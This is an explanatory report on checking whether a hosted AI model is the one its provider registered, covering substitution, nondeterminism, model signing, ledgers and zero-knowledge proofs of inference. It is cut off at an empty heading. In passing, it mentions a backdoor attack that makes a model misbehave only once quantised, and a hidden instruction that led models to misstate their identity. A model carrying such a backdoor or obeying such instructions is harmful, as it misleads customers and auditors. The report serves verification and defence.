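# Fingerprints, blockchain registries and zero-knowledge proofs for verifying the authenticity of AI models

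## What it means for a deployed AI model to be authentic

A deployed AI model is authentic if it is the same model that its provider registered under that name. Customers often can't inspect the model themselves, because companies offer many AI models, including most of the strongest language models, only as a hosted service. A customer sends text to the provider's computers, which run the model and send text back, without getting a copy of the model. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several kinds of evidence that could let an outsider check the provider's claim, including digests of the model's files, public registries, statistical fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs.

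Suppose an auditor tests a language model on medical questions in spring and finds its error rate acceptable. The provider registers the model under a name and version number. In autumn, a hospital sends a prompt to the service of that name and receives a text response. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a design for proving the outputs of language models, such a client cannot tell which model produced the text, whether the provider compressed the model more than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, or whether it made the random choices honestly.

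Asking a model to identify itself does not help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put questions such as "Who are you?" to several open models, 500 times each. The answers gave a family name and a developer at best. The models answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. When the researchers added a hidden instruction telling models from other companies that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, most of them answered accordingly.

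Like the hospital, an outside auditor cannot confirm that the model it tested is the model in service, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out, and its results hold only for the model it tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI verification that the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, says that one of the main uses of proving which version is running is to let an auditor distinguish the evaluated model from a modified one to which the results no longer apply. Cai and colleagues warn that even compressing a model or training it a little further may unintentionally change its safety or biases.

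An authentic model is not necessarily accurate, safe or lawful, since it may have had the same faults when it was registered. Conversely, a provider that retrains its model to remove a dangerous flaw improves it, but the new version is inauthentic until the provider registers it. *AI Identification* (2026), a proposed framework for registering AI systems, makes the same distinction. It covers whether a deployed system is the one that someone registered, evaluated and approved, and leaves the evaluation and approval to others. A valid proof may also apply to a different version of a model from the one that was audited. Solberg's system, for example, proves the outputs of a whole-number version of a language model. On a standard test text, that version's most probable next word or word-piece matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions, and an audit of the original would not cover it.

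### Four links between the register and the answer

In this report, a model is a large file of numbers, called *weights*, together with the program that uses them. Training sets the values of the weights, and running the trained model on an input to get an output is called *inference*. A toy model might have two weights, 0.5 and 2, and multiply each by an input number and add the results. Inputs of 4 and 1 then give 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 4. If the first weight is changed to 0.6, the same inputs give 4.4. A language model does this sort of arithmetic with far more weights. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has about 400 billion. A language model turns text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

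The claim "this answer came from the registered model" then splits into four smaller claims.

1. **The file link.** A fixed identifier picks out exactly one file of weights.
2. **The record link.** The register still holds the identifier that the provider entered, and nobody has altered it.
3. **The loading link.** The file that the server has loaded is that file.
4. **The answer link.** The server computed this answer from those weights and this prompt.

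Each link needs its own evidence. A provider can publish a correct identifier in a reliable register and then load a different model. It can also load the registered file on nine of its ten servers and send a tenth of the requests to the last one, which runs something else. Evidence for the answer link is the most useful to the hospital, because proof that an answer was computed from the registered weights also shows that the provider had those weights, but it covers only the answers it accompanies.

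Solberg writes the answer link as an equation, y = F(W, x, r). F is the procedure that computes the answer y from the weights W, the prompt x and the *seed* r, a starting number that fixes all the random choices in the procedure. The equation is useful beyond Solberg's system because any cheating or accident changes at least one of its terms.

### How the links break

The most common worry is *model substitution*, in which a provider serves a different, smaller or altered model under the advertised name. The possible substitutes Cai and colleagues list include a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a further-trained variant and a model from another family. The motive is usually money, though a provider may also reroute requests because the right model is overloaded. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving the answers of commercial services, adds ways to cut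 costs without changing the weights file, such as skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation or sending back a stored reply to a similar request.

| Change | Term that changes | Weights altered? | Link that breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, older or unrelated model | W, often F | Yes | Loading; answer, if only some requests go to it |
| Quantised weights | W | Yes | Loading |
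| Fine-tuning after registration | W | Yes | Loading |
| Insider edits the weights | W | Yes | Loading |
| Skipped layers, cruder arithmetic | F | No | Answer |
| Dropped part of the user's text | x | No | Answer |
| Changed hidden prompt | x | No | Answer, if the register covers the prompt |
| Random choices rigged | r | No | Answer |
| Stored reply, or text altered on its way out | y | No | Answer |

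*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples, and it changes some or all of the weights. A provider may fine-tune a model for a good reason, such as making it more polite, and forget that the registered file no longer matches the model customers use.

*Quantisation* means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so 0.37 and 0.41 may both end up as 0.4. The copy needs about a quarter of the memory and gives slightly different answers. Whether it is still "the same model" is partly a matter of convention. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of how to audit such services from outside, calls serving a 4-bit copy in place of a 16-bit reference a "same-weights cheat". This is fair in the sense that both copies come from one training run, but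 the files differ, so an identifier tied to the exact file will not match the copy. A server can also open the registered file and quantise the numbers only as it loads them into memory, and a check of the file on disk would then find nothing wrong. The loading link therefore has to cover the numbers the server computes with.

A *hidden prompt*, or system prompt, is text that the provider places before the user's, with instructions about tone, topics and refusals. It can change a model's behavior considerably without changing its weights. *AI Identification* ties a system's identity to its weights, so a provider could rewrite the hidden prompt and keep the same identity. Song's published identifier covers the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for making random choices, so a rewritten prompt would no longer match it. The broader identifier is clearly better for the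 hospital, since the auditor tested the model with a particular hidden prompt. However, the provider must publish a new identifier whenever it changes a sentence of the prompt.

Someone other than the provider may be responsible when a deployed model is not authentic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic post that gives two examples: a routing service that quietly swaps in a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the stream of tokens between server and user. The AViD summary also mentions insiders, and notes that developers have their own reasons to check whether anyone has interfered with a model in service. A later section covers audits of live services, which examine how often any of this happens.

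### The cryptographic tools

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, the *digest*. The widely used function SHA-256 gives a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same digest, but even a small change to the input gives a very different one. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The weights of Llama 4 Maverick at 16 bits each would fill about 800 gigabytes, but their digest would still be 64 characters long. Some files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests. But nobody knows a feasible way to find two such files for SHA-256, so a digest can stand in for a file.

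A *digital signature* ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a value from the message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the value and the message belong together. Suppose the auditor signs the sentence "The model with digest 2cf24dba… passed on 3 March." If someone changes March to May, the check fails. Under the usual standard of security, an attacker who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). The check will still succeed if the auditor signs a false sentence.

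A *commitment* is a published value that binds its maker to some hidden data. According to Balan and colleagues, it reveals nothing about the data (hiding), and its maker cannot later claim that it was made from different data (binding). For example, someone who wants to prove that she predicted a football score of 2–1 can hash the score together with a long random number, publish the digest before the match, and reveal both the score and the number afterwards. Without the random number, anyone could hash all the likely scores and see which one matches. A provider can similarly commit to its secret weights when it registers a model, so that it cannot later claim to have registered a different one.

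A *Merkle tree* extends the idea to data in many pieces. For example, a file's owner might cut it into four pieces, A, B, C and D, and hash each one. The owner then hashes the digests of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results into a single value, the root, which commits to the whole file. To show that C belongs to the file, the owner hands over C, the digest of D and the joint digest of A and B. The checker recomputes the root from these and compares it with the original. In a file of about a million pieces, checking one piece takes only twenty such digests. Solberg's system uses such a root as its commitment to the model's weights. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, anyone can also recompute the root.

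The last tool is the *zero-knowledge proof*, in which a *prover* convinces a *verifier* that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look the same to him, and the prover says that their colours differ. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is which colour.

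Balan and colleagues list three properties of a zero-knowledge proof. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the statement is true (zero knowledge). In practice, soundness leaves a small chance of error, like the one in a million above, and designers state how small it is. For AI models, the prover is usually the provider, which might prove that it holds the committed weights (a *proof of possession*) or that a given answer came from them (a *proof of inference*). Only a proof of inference bears on the answer link. A later section explains how to build one for billions of multiplications.

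### Why the same weights can give different answers

An outsider who has the weights can't reliably check whether a deployed model is authentic by running the same prompt and comparing the answers, because the answers often differ even when nobody has cheated.

One reason is that a language model normally picks each token at random, deliberately, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one. At higher temperatures, a fair comparison needs the random seed. Solberg requires a seed that the server did not choose, because otherwise the server could try many seeds and keep the answer its operator preferred.

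The other reason lies in the arithmetic, and it remains at temperature zero. Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating point*, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. As a result the order of additions matters. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post of September 2025 from an AI company, gives an extreme example with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

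- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with 10²⁰ that it is lost to rounding. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Inside a model the discrepancies are far smaller, but they can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens the model chooses. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and wrote "know". In another run with the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and wrote "have". Everything after that word could then differ too. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in twelve set-ups that varied the type of processor, the number of processors and the number of requests handled together. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight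 reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, even though the weights were unchanged and the model always chose the most probable token. The variation disappeared when they computed with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

Yuan and colleagues say the order of additions changes from one request to the next because of how the processor schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputes this, because repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one graphics processor gives results that are identical in every bit. It attributes the changes mainly to *batching*. Servers handle many users' requests together, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026), which presents a system for making inference repeatable, describes the same mechanism.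 *DiFR* (2025) notes that in models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, or experts, the choice of expert may also depend on what else is in the batch, so other users' requests can affect the computation further.

This disagreement matters for verification. If thread timing were to blame, no record of a run would be enough to repeat it. If batching is to blame, engineers can keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. Thinking Machines tested this on a large open model, giving it the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. Without the change, the runs produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens; at the next, 992 runs placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With the change, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the running time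 from 26 seconds to 42, with little tuning. The experiment is good evidence for the batching account, though it held the hardware and software constant. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists other things that change the order of additions, including the model of graphics processor, and an outsider is unlikely to own the provider's exact equipment.

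A mismatch between two runs does not by itself show that the provider substituted another model. A verifier of the answer link must either make the arithmetic exactly repeatable, as Solberg does with whole numbers, or decide how much difference to tolerate. A dishonest provider could exploit that tolerance by serving a lightly quantised model, since its results also differ only slightly from the original's.

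### Two meanings of "fingerprint"

Sources on this subject use "fingerprint" in three ways. Mint's *What is FlashProve?*, a newspaper article about a proof-of-inference prototype from Anthropic, says that developers would publish a "cryptographic fingerprint" of each model, meaning a commitment to its weights. Cai and colleagues use the word for habits of style that let a trained classifier guess which model wrote a text. In *AI Identification*, the fingerprint is the weights themselves, which are hashed to produce the identifier.

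The difference matters when a model changes. Changing one bit of the file produces an entirely different digest. From here on, "fingerprint" means a statistical trait of the model's behaviour or weights. Investigators value such traits because they can survive compression and further training. Balan and colleagues describe a similar pair of methods for labelling photographs. A "hard" binding relies on a digest and fails after any edit, while a "soft" binding relies on a content fingerprint or watermark and still works after the picture is cropped or resized.

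A matching digest shows with practical certainty that two files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the other file is a near-copy or a different model. A matching fingerprint is evidence, with some rate of error, that two models are the same or related. If the provider in the opening case had fine-tuned its model on a few hundred examples over the summer, the digest would no longer match the register, but the fingerprint quite possibly would still match.

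## What digests, signatures and ledgers can guarantee

A customer who downloads a model can compute its digest, but needs the provider's published value to compare it with. In *model signing*, the provider signs a list of digests, and anyone who has the files can check them against the list. Signing supports the file link, and a public ledger of signatures supports the record link. Neither shows which model a remote server is running.

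According to Google (2025), an attacker could slightly alter a model's weights, add hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger, or plant code in the model file that runs on a user's computer when they open it. A customer who checks the signature will detect any of these changes made after the provider signed the model.

### Signing a model step by step

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, publishes a free program that signs models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's signature format, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, a cross-industry group.

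The provider first chooses a file format, because the digest depends on the exact bytes. The format also affects security, because *pickle* files can contain code that runs when someone opens them, while Safetensors files contain only data. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives banning pickle files as an example of a rule a customer might enforce.

Next, the program hashes the model's files. For a language model, these usually include the weights, the settings, and the table for splitting text into tokens. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program can hash each file whole or in pieces. Hashing in pieces helps with very large models because several processors can share the work.

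The program then lists the file names and their digests in a *manifest*, which the provider signs once. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why two simpler methods work badly. If the provider signed every file separately, someone could combine the settings from one version with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. If the provider signed the whole package as one file, a customer who needed only part of it would have to download and check all of it. The program must write the manifest in a fixed order and layout, because the same entries in another order would have a different digest. The manifest's digest can then serve as a short identifier for the whole model.

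The provider can sign with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which the signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a public key to that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signing program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which Sigstore says adds a timestamp before publishing them. The signature, the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry go into a small separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files.

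According to Sigstore, its program on the customer's side checks the signature, the identity in the certificate, the certificate itself, and the proof that the entry is in the log. For a model, it also hashes the downloaded files again and compares the hashes with the manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this on one of IBM's Granite models. The check succeeded after signing, but failed with the message "Signature mismatch" after someone deleted one settings file.

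The customer must know whose signature to expect. An attacker could tamper with a Granite model and sign it with his own account, and the signature would still be valid. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells customers to accept only signatures from Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

It also matters when a model is signed and checked. The Coalition for Secure AI advises providers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. It also advises whoever runs the model to check the signature just before loading the file into memory. If the customer runs the model, this check is almost enough to establish the loading link. In a hosted service, the provider runs the check, and the hospital has to trust the provider's report of the result.

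*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that the provider also sign every answer. The text is one vendor's draft for an internet standard and is due to expire on 2 October 2026. Each signature would cover the digests of the prompt, the answer and the weights in service. The provider could not later deny having sent that answer to that prompt, which would be useful in a lawsuit. But a provider that had swapped the model could sign the answer together with the digest of the registered weights, and the customer's check would succeed.

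### One model with two digests

A digest identifies a file, but customers usually care about the model, which can be stored in different files. One format might store the toy model's weights, 0.5 and 2, as four bytes each with the least significant byte first, giving 00 00 00 3F 00 00 00 40 in hexadecimal. Another might reverse the bytes of each number, giving 3F 00 00 00 40 00 00 00. The weights and the model's answers are the same in both cases, but the digests look nothing alike. Real formats also differ in their headers, the order of the layers and how they divide the weights among files.

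There are two ways around this. A website that offers one model in several formats can list the files for all of them in a single signed manifest, as the Coalition for Secure AI suggests, and each customer checks only the files they use. Sharif would instead hash the model's numbers, layer by layer in an agreed order, so that every format gives the same digest. This digest is the better identifier for a register because a provider could change formats without registering again. The method works only if everyone orders and encodes the numbers by the same rule, which Sharif's draft does not define.

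A digest also doesn't show how large a change is. Flipping the last bit of the weight 0.5 changes it to 0.50000006, which no user would notice. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would wreck the model. Retraining from scratch changes practically every weight. In all three cases, the digest stops matching. A manifest with a separate digest for each layer shows which layers changed, but not by how much.

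This creates extra work for honest providers. The Coalition for Secure AI says that a producer must sign a model again after fine-tuning, quantising or otherwise altering it. For quantised copies, Sharif proposes a signed record containing the digests of both versions and, for each layer, the largest difference and the mean squared difference between the old and new weights. Anyone with both files can recompute these figures, but outsiders can't do so for a closed-weight model. Sharif also cites research on an attack, with a reported success rate of 88.7%, in which a model seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised.

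### What a ledger adds

A signature shows who made a statement, but not when, or whether the signer has made a conflicting one. Suppose a provider registers model A in March. In June it switches to model B and signs a record that names B but is dated March. Both signatures are valid, and a customer who sees only the second record will believe B was the registered model all along.

A ledger prevents backdating by putting entries in order. If the record for model B comes after entries that other people saw in May, it can't date from March. The ledger's timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the model may be much older.

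The order would be worthless if the operator could quietly rewrite it. A transparency log guards against this with a Merkle tree. Suppose the log has four entries, A to D, whose root is R₄, and a *monitor* (anyone who watches the log) saves R₄. The operator then adds entries E and F. The new root is

R₆ = hash(R₄, hash(E, F)).

The operator publishes R₆ and gives the monitor hash(E, F). The monitor combines this with the saved R₄ and checks that the result is R₆. If the operator had altered entry B in the meantime, the first four entries would give a different root, and the check would fail. Sigstore invites outsiders to audit Rekor in this way and has built free software for it.

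This check does not catch a dishonest operator who keeps two logs, each consistent in itself, and shows one to the auditor and the other to the hospital. A reader's comment on the technology news site LWN (2021) noted that the software underneath Sigstore did not yet protect against this "split view" attack. Sigsum (2022), a set of notes from another log project, describes a remedy in which independent *witnesses* check each new root against the last one they saw and add their own signatures. A customer who insists on witnesses' signatures is safe from a dishonest operator even when offline, as long as enough of the witnesses are honest. According to the same notes, Rekor at that time had no system for outsiders to compare the roots they had seen, and Sigstore planned to rely on several independent logs instead.

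### Four kinds of ledger

A model register could use any of four kinds of ledger. In a signed database, one operator signs every entry and can replace any entry at any time. A transparency log also has one operator, but outsiders can detect changes to past entries. In a *permissioned blockchain*, a fixed group of members must agree on each new batch of entries, called a block. In a *public blockchain*, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can take part in agreeing on blocks, and the rules make it very expensive for a minority to take over.

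| | Signed database | Transparency log | Permissioned blockchain | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rewrite past entries? | The operator | The operator, but monitors can prove it | A large enough group of members | Whoever controls most of the network's computing power or deposits |
| Who can show readers different histories? | The operator | The operator, unless witnesses co-sign | A large enough group of members | A website through which people read the chain |
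| Who pays? | The operator | The operator, and those who monitor | The members | The registrant, with a fee per entry |
| What if a thief has a registrant's key? | The operator blocks the key and corrects the record | The owner can see the false entries and have them revoked | The members agree to block the key | The thief can act as the owner, unless the rules provide for recovery |
| How does someone revoke an entry? | The operator deletes or marks it | With a later entry | With a later entry that members accept | With a later entry, under rules fixed in advance |

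A permissioned blockchain can prevent readers from receiving conflicting histories if few enough of its members are dishonest. Suppose seven regulators run one, and each block needs five signatures. Two conflicting blocks would need ten signatures from seven regulators, so at least three must have signed both. An honest regulator never signs two conflicting blocks, so readers can receive two valid histories if three or more regulators are dishonest, but not if fewer are.

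A transparency log whose roots need signatures from five of seven witnesses gives the same protection against conflicting histories, by the same arithmetic, but its witnesses take no part in deciding which entries the log accepts.

A transparency log and a blockchain can also be combined, as one programmer's project shows. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* (losfair, 2024) presents a working program that makes Ethereum a witness to Rekor, Sigstore's log. Rekor does most of the recording at low cost, and anyone who wanted to rewrite its history unnoticed would have to rewrite Ethereum's too.

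### Stolen keys and withdrawn models

Anyone who copies a provider's private key can sign a tampered model in the provider's name. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders at a software company signed malicious files. Unless a ledger records when each signature was made, the thief can also put any date on a signature, so customers can no longer trust anything signed with that key, even models signed years before the theft. A ledger lets them keep trusting the entries from before the theft. *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths*, a post by the security company Chainguard, adds that the ledger shows exactly which file was signed, so the key's owner can reject one bad file instead of everything signed with the key.

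Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave a thief no long-lasting key to steal. But a thief can still break into the account that the provider signs with, and an employee may already have access to it. Sigstore relies on the log to expose such cases, because a provider that searches it for its own name will find any signature it did not make. Trail of Bits, a security company, reported in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025) that it was preparing monitoring software for general use, which would notify owners of new signatures in their name. The notice arrives after the false entry is public, when some customers may already have downloaded the model.

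Revoking a model is awkward in any append-only record. A provider that discovers a dangerous flaw can't delete the model's entry, so it adds a second entry to record the withdrawal. The proof that the first entry is in the log remains valid but doesn't show whether a withdrawal came later. A hospital that checks a saved proof offline will accept a model that the provider withdrew last week. A register therefore also needs a signed, recently dated list of currently approved models, and customers have to consult it.

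Sharif's draft handles stolen keys by having providers publish a list of their valid keys at a standard web address. At least monthly, providers would replace the keys that sign answers, leaving each old key on the list for a recommended 30 days. If someone stole a key, the provider would remove it at once and publish a signed notice, and customers would have to reject every answer signed with it, including genuine answers from before the theft. That would be a serious problem for a hospital that had filed thousands of them in patients' records.

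Theft of a key is hardest to remedy on a public blockchain. A program on the chain sets the rules for changing an entry, and if it accepts only the owner's key, a thief who has the key can do anything the owner could. A designer can give an administrator the power to reverse a theft, but then everyone has to trust the administrator, which they wanted a blockchain to avoid.

### Whether a model register needs a blockchain

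The case for a blockchain is strongest when no single operator is acceptable to everyone. For example, regulators in Brazil, India and the United States might share a register with providers from a dozen countries. If one company or agency ran it, the operator's government could order it to refuse or delay a foreign provider's entries, or to shut the register down during a trade dispute. Witnesses can expose an operator that alters an entry, but they can't force it to accept new ones.

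*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and blockchains can be used for AI, and AI for blockchains, calls robust availability a key feature of blockchains. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although other chains have had repeated ones. In principle, blockchains also resist censorship, so people can keep using them even if opponents control some of the computers that run them. The survey makes these points about blockchains in general, and applying them to model registers is an inference.

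A blockchain also gives everyone the same order of entries. If two companies claim the same model on the same day in separate logs, neither log can show which claim came first, but a shared chain records one before the other.

Sigstore's supporters think that a transparency log is enough without a blockchain. Hinds and Torres-Arias point out in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs* that a registrant on a public blockchain must pay for each entry in the chain's own currency. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* adds that public blockchains often end up with a central entry point anyway. A hospital, for example, would probably read the chain through a company's website and so depend on that company. If a log operator refuses entries, Sigstore answers that anyone can post to as many logs as they like. Sigsum's notes object that signers would then have to submit the same entries to all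 the logs and monitor them all, and customers would have to consult or trust several.

That burden seems manageable for a model register. If five regulators each ran a log, a provider releasing ten models a year would make fifty entries, which a script could do. The order of entries across logs also rarely matters for authenticity, because the hospital needs to know whether its provider registered this model, not whether another company registered it first. So a log with independent witnesses is probably enough for checking a deployed model against a register. A blockchain becomes worth using if registrants have good reason to fear that every available operator will refuse them, or if the register has to settle who owns a model.

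### The entry problem

All four kinds of ledger preserve what people submit, whether or not it is true. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares the log to a bulletin board where anyone can post and nobody can remove a post, and readers have to judge for themselves what to believe.

Allen and colleagues make the same point about provenance records, which document where a picture, video or text came from. Some projects put these records on a blockchain in the hope of separating human work from AI output. One AI video generator, Everlyn, automatically registers a digest of each video it makes. Allen and colleagues write that a blockchain in this role provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". If a detector wrongly labels a photograph as AI-generated and someone records the label on a chain, the error stays there permanently. The chain's users still have to trust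 whatever device or program made the original record. For instance, someone could display an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The file would carry a valid signature marking it as a real photograph, because it is a photograph of a screen.

The survey also covers blockchain records about models, which developers could use to commit publicly to their training data, training methods and safety filters. But storing large files on a chain is expensive, and existing projects seem to keep much of the data elsewhere, often where users can't reach it. A register of model digests avoids this problem because each digest takes only 32 bytes, but the entries can still be false.

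Checking the ledger would not reveal several kinds of false entry in a model register. The provider might have given the auditor one file and registered the digest of another. An engineer might have picked the wrong folder. The entry might record a pass on a test the model never took.

A fairly simple remedy for the first case is for the auditor to sign its result together with the digest of the file it tested. The register then no longer depends on the provider's account of which file was tested. This requires access to the weights, which providers of closed-weight models may refuse.

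Coalition for Secure AI gives a more general answer, recommending that each entry name the person or organisation that vouches for it, that customers decide whose word they accept, and that they trust a signer less after a false claim. People treat accountants and building inspectors this way, and it works tolerably well when someone eventually discovers the false claims. But if a provider registers the wrong file and nobody compares it with the one the auditor tested, the provider's reputation doesn't suffer.

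### Two prototypes

In *PK-PoMLO*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2026) built an ownership registry on a public blockchain. The owner signs a message about the model and derives a 128-bit mark from the signature. A short round of extra training then hides the mark in one layer of the model, and the owner records the signature and public key on the chain. In a dispute, a verifier checks the chain and the signature. If that does not settle it, the verifier extracts the mark from the model under the owner's supervision and counts how many bits differ from the registered mark.

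Park and colleagues tested the system on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with about 235,000 weights, and on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum. The marked network recognised about 96% of digits correctly, about as many as an unmarked one, and fewer than 1% of the extracted bits were wrong. A stranger's random mark would match about half the bits. The calculated chance that it differs in at most a fifth of the bits, the loosest limit they consider, is about one in a trillion. They also tried a million random keys, and the results agreed with the theory, but a million trials are too few to measure a chance that small.

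Unlike the design, the prototype derives the mark from the owner's public key instead of the signature. Anyone can compute that mark and train it into another model, so finding it there doesn't prove that the owner made the model. Park and colleagues don't report the fees for an entry or any attempt to remove the mark. A thief who steals an unregistered model can still mark it and register it first, and the chain will correctly show that his claim is the earliest.

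*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) tackles the entry problem more directly by having a neutral platform make the record. The record is a signed *AI bill of materials*, a structured list of the data, settings and software that went into a model. A developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings, and the platform does the training itself. It then hashes the inputs and results, writes the list and signs it with its own key. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because such code could falsify the record.

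In the tests, run on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, the extra work took about 0.4 seconds per job. That was about 3% of a 13-second training run and under 0.2% of a 231-second one. The extra time stayed constant because only the number of passes through the data changed between runs. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so the tests do not show how much time the extra work would add for an 800-gigabyte model.

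The platform currently supports only simple classification and prediction tasks in TensorFlow, a widely used programming framework for AI. A company training a large language model with its own software would have to give up most of its freedom to experiment in order to use it. The platform signs everything with a single key, so someone who stole the key could forge any bill of materials. Connecting the platform to a public log such as Rekor is planned but not yet done. The platform also accepts any data in the right format, so a developer could upload deliberately poisoned examples and the bill of materials would still record their digest correctly.

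## How a zero-knowledge proof shows which model produced an answer

Signatures and ledgers don't show which model produced a given answer. A proof of inference is meant to show this. The provider sends the proof, a file of numbers, with each answer, and the customer's computer checks it against a published commitment to the model's weights. If those weights would not have produced that answer to that prompt, the check will almost certainly fail. The customer doesn't need the weights or the hardware to run the model.

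### The claim

The provider claims to know weights W that match the published commitment and satisfy y = F(W, x, r), where F is the procedure, x the prompt, r the seed and y the answer. The customer knows everything in this claim except W.

A commitment is far shorter than the weights, so many sets of weights match it, even though nobody can find a second one. For almost any answer, there may therefore be matching weights that would produce it. A useful proof has to show that the provider actually knows such weights, not just that they exist. Cryptographers call this stronger property *knowledge soundness*, and Song requires it.

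Solberg adds two conditions to the claim. The first is that the answer ends where the model would have stopped, because otherwise the provider could cut an answer short and still prove the part it sent. The second is that the seed is a hash of the commitment, the prompt, the sampling settings and a random number the customer sends with the prompt, so the provider can't choose the seed.

Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge apply to this claim with two qualifications. A provider that ran a different model can still make a valid proof if that model happened to give exactly the answer the registered one would have given. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, but the hospital may still learn the model's design. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's prototype FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture.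 Most of the details below come from Solberg's system, which is sound but not zero-knowledge.

### Whole numbers instead of fractions

A zero-knowledge proof shows that exact equations hold, but floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. Most designers therefore first convert the model to integer arithmetic.

If each weight is stored as a whole number of 32nds, the toy model's weights of 0.5 and 2 become 16 and 64. Inputs of 4 and 1 give 16 × 4 + 64 × 1 = 128, and 128/32 = 4, as before. The altered weight of 0.6 equals 19.2/32, which rounds to 19/32, so the result is 140/32 = 4.375 instead of 4.4. Rounding errors like this are why a whole-number model sometimes produces a different word from the original. Solberg stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, with a separate power of two as the scale for each column of weights.

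Division is awkward to prove directly, so the prover supplies the result and the verifier checks it by multiplying. To round 140/32 to the nearest whole number, the prover supplies 4, and the verifier checks that 140 + 16 − 32 × 4, which equals 28, lies between 0 and 31. Supplying 3 would give 60 and supplying 5 would give −4, so only 4 passes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) treats square roots the same way. If the prover claims that the square root of 50, rounded down, is 7, the verifier checks that 7² ≤ 50 < 8².

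The provider then has to serve the whole-number version to its customers. If it serves the usual floating-point version, an honest answer may differ from the one it can prove. Infobae reports this as a stated limit of FlashProve, which also assumes the model always picks the most probable token.

Song tries to avoid the problem by leaving the floating-point model as it is. The provider records the intermediate results and commits to them, then proves that each step in a random sample is correct to within a rounding tolerance. This would catch a provider that sent the whole request to a cheaper model, since nearly every step would be wrong. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation or tokens would raise the number of samples from 315 to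 2,073, and the work of proving grows roughly in proportion.

### Fixing the numbers in advance

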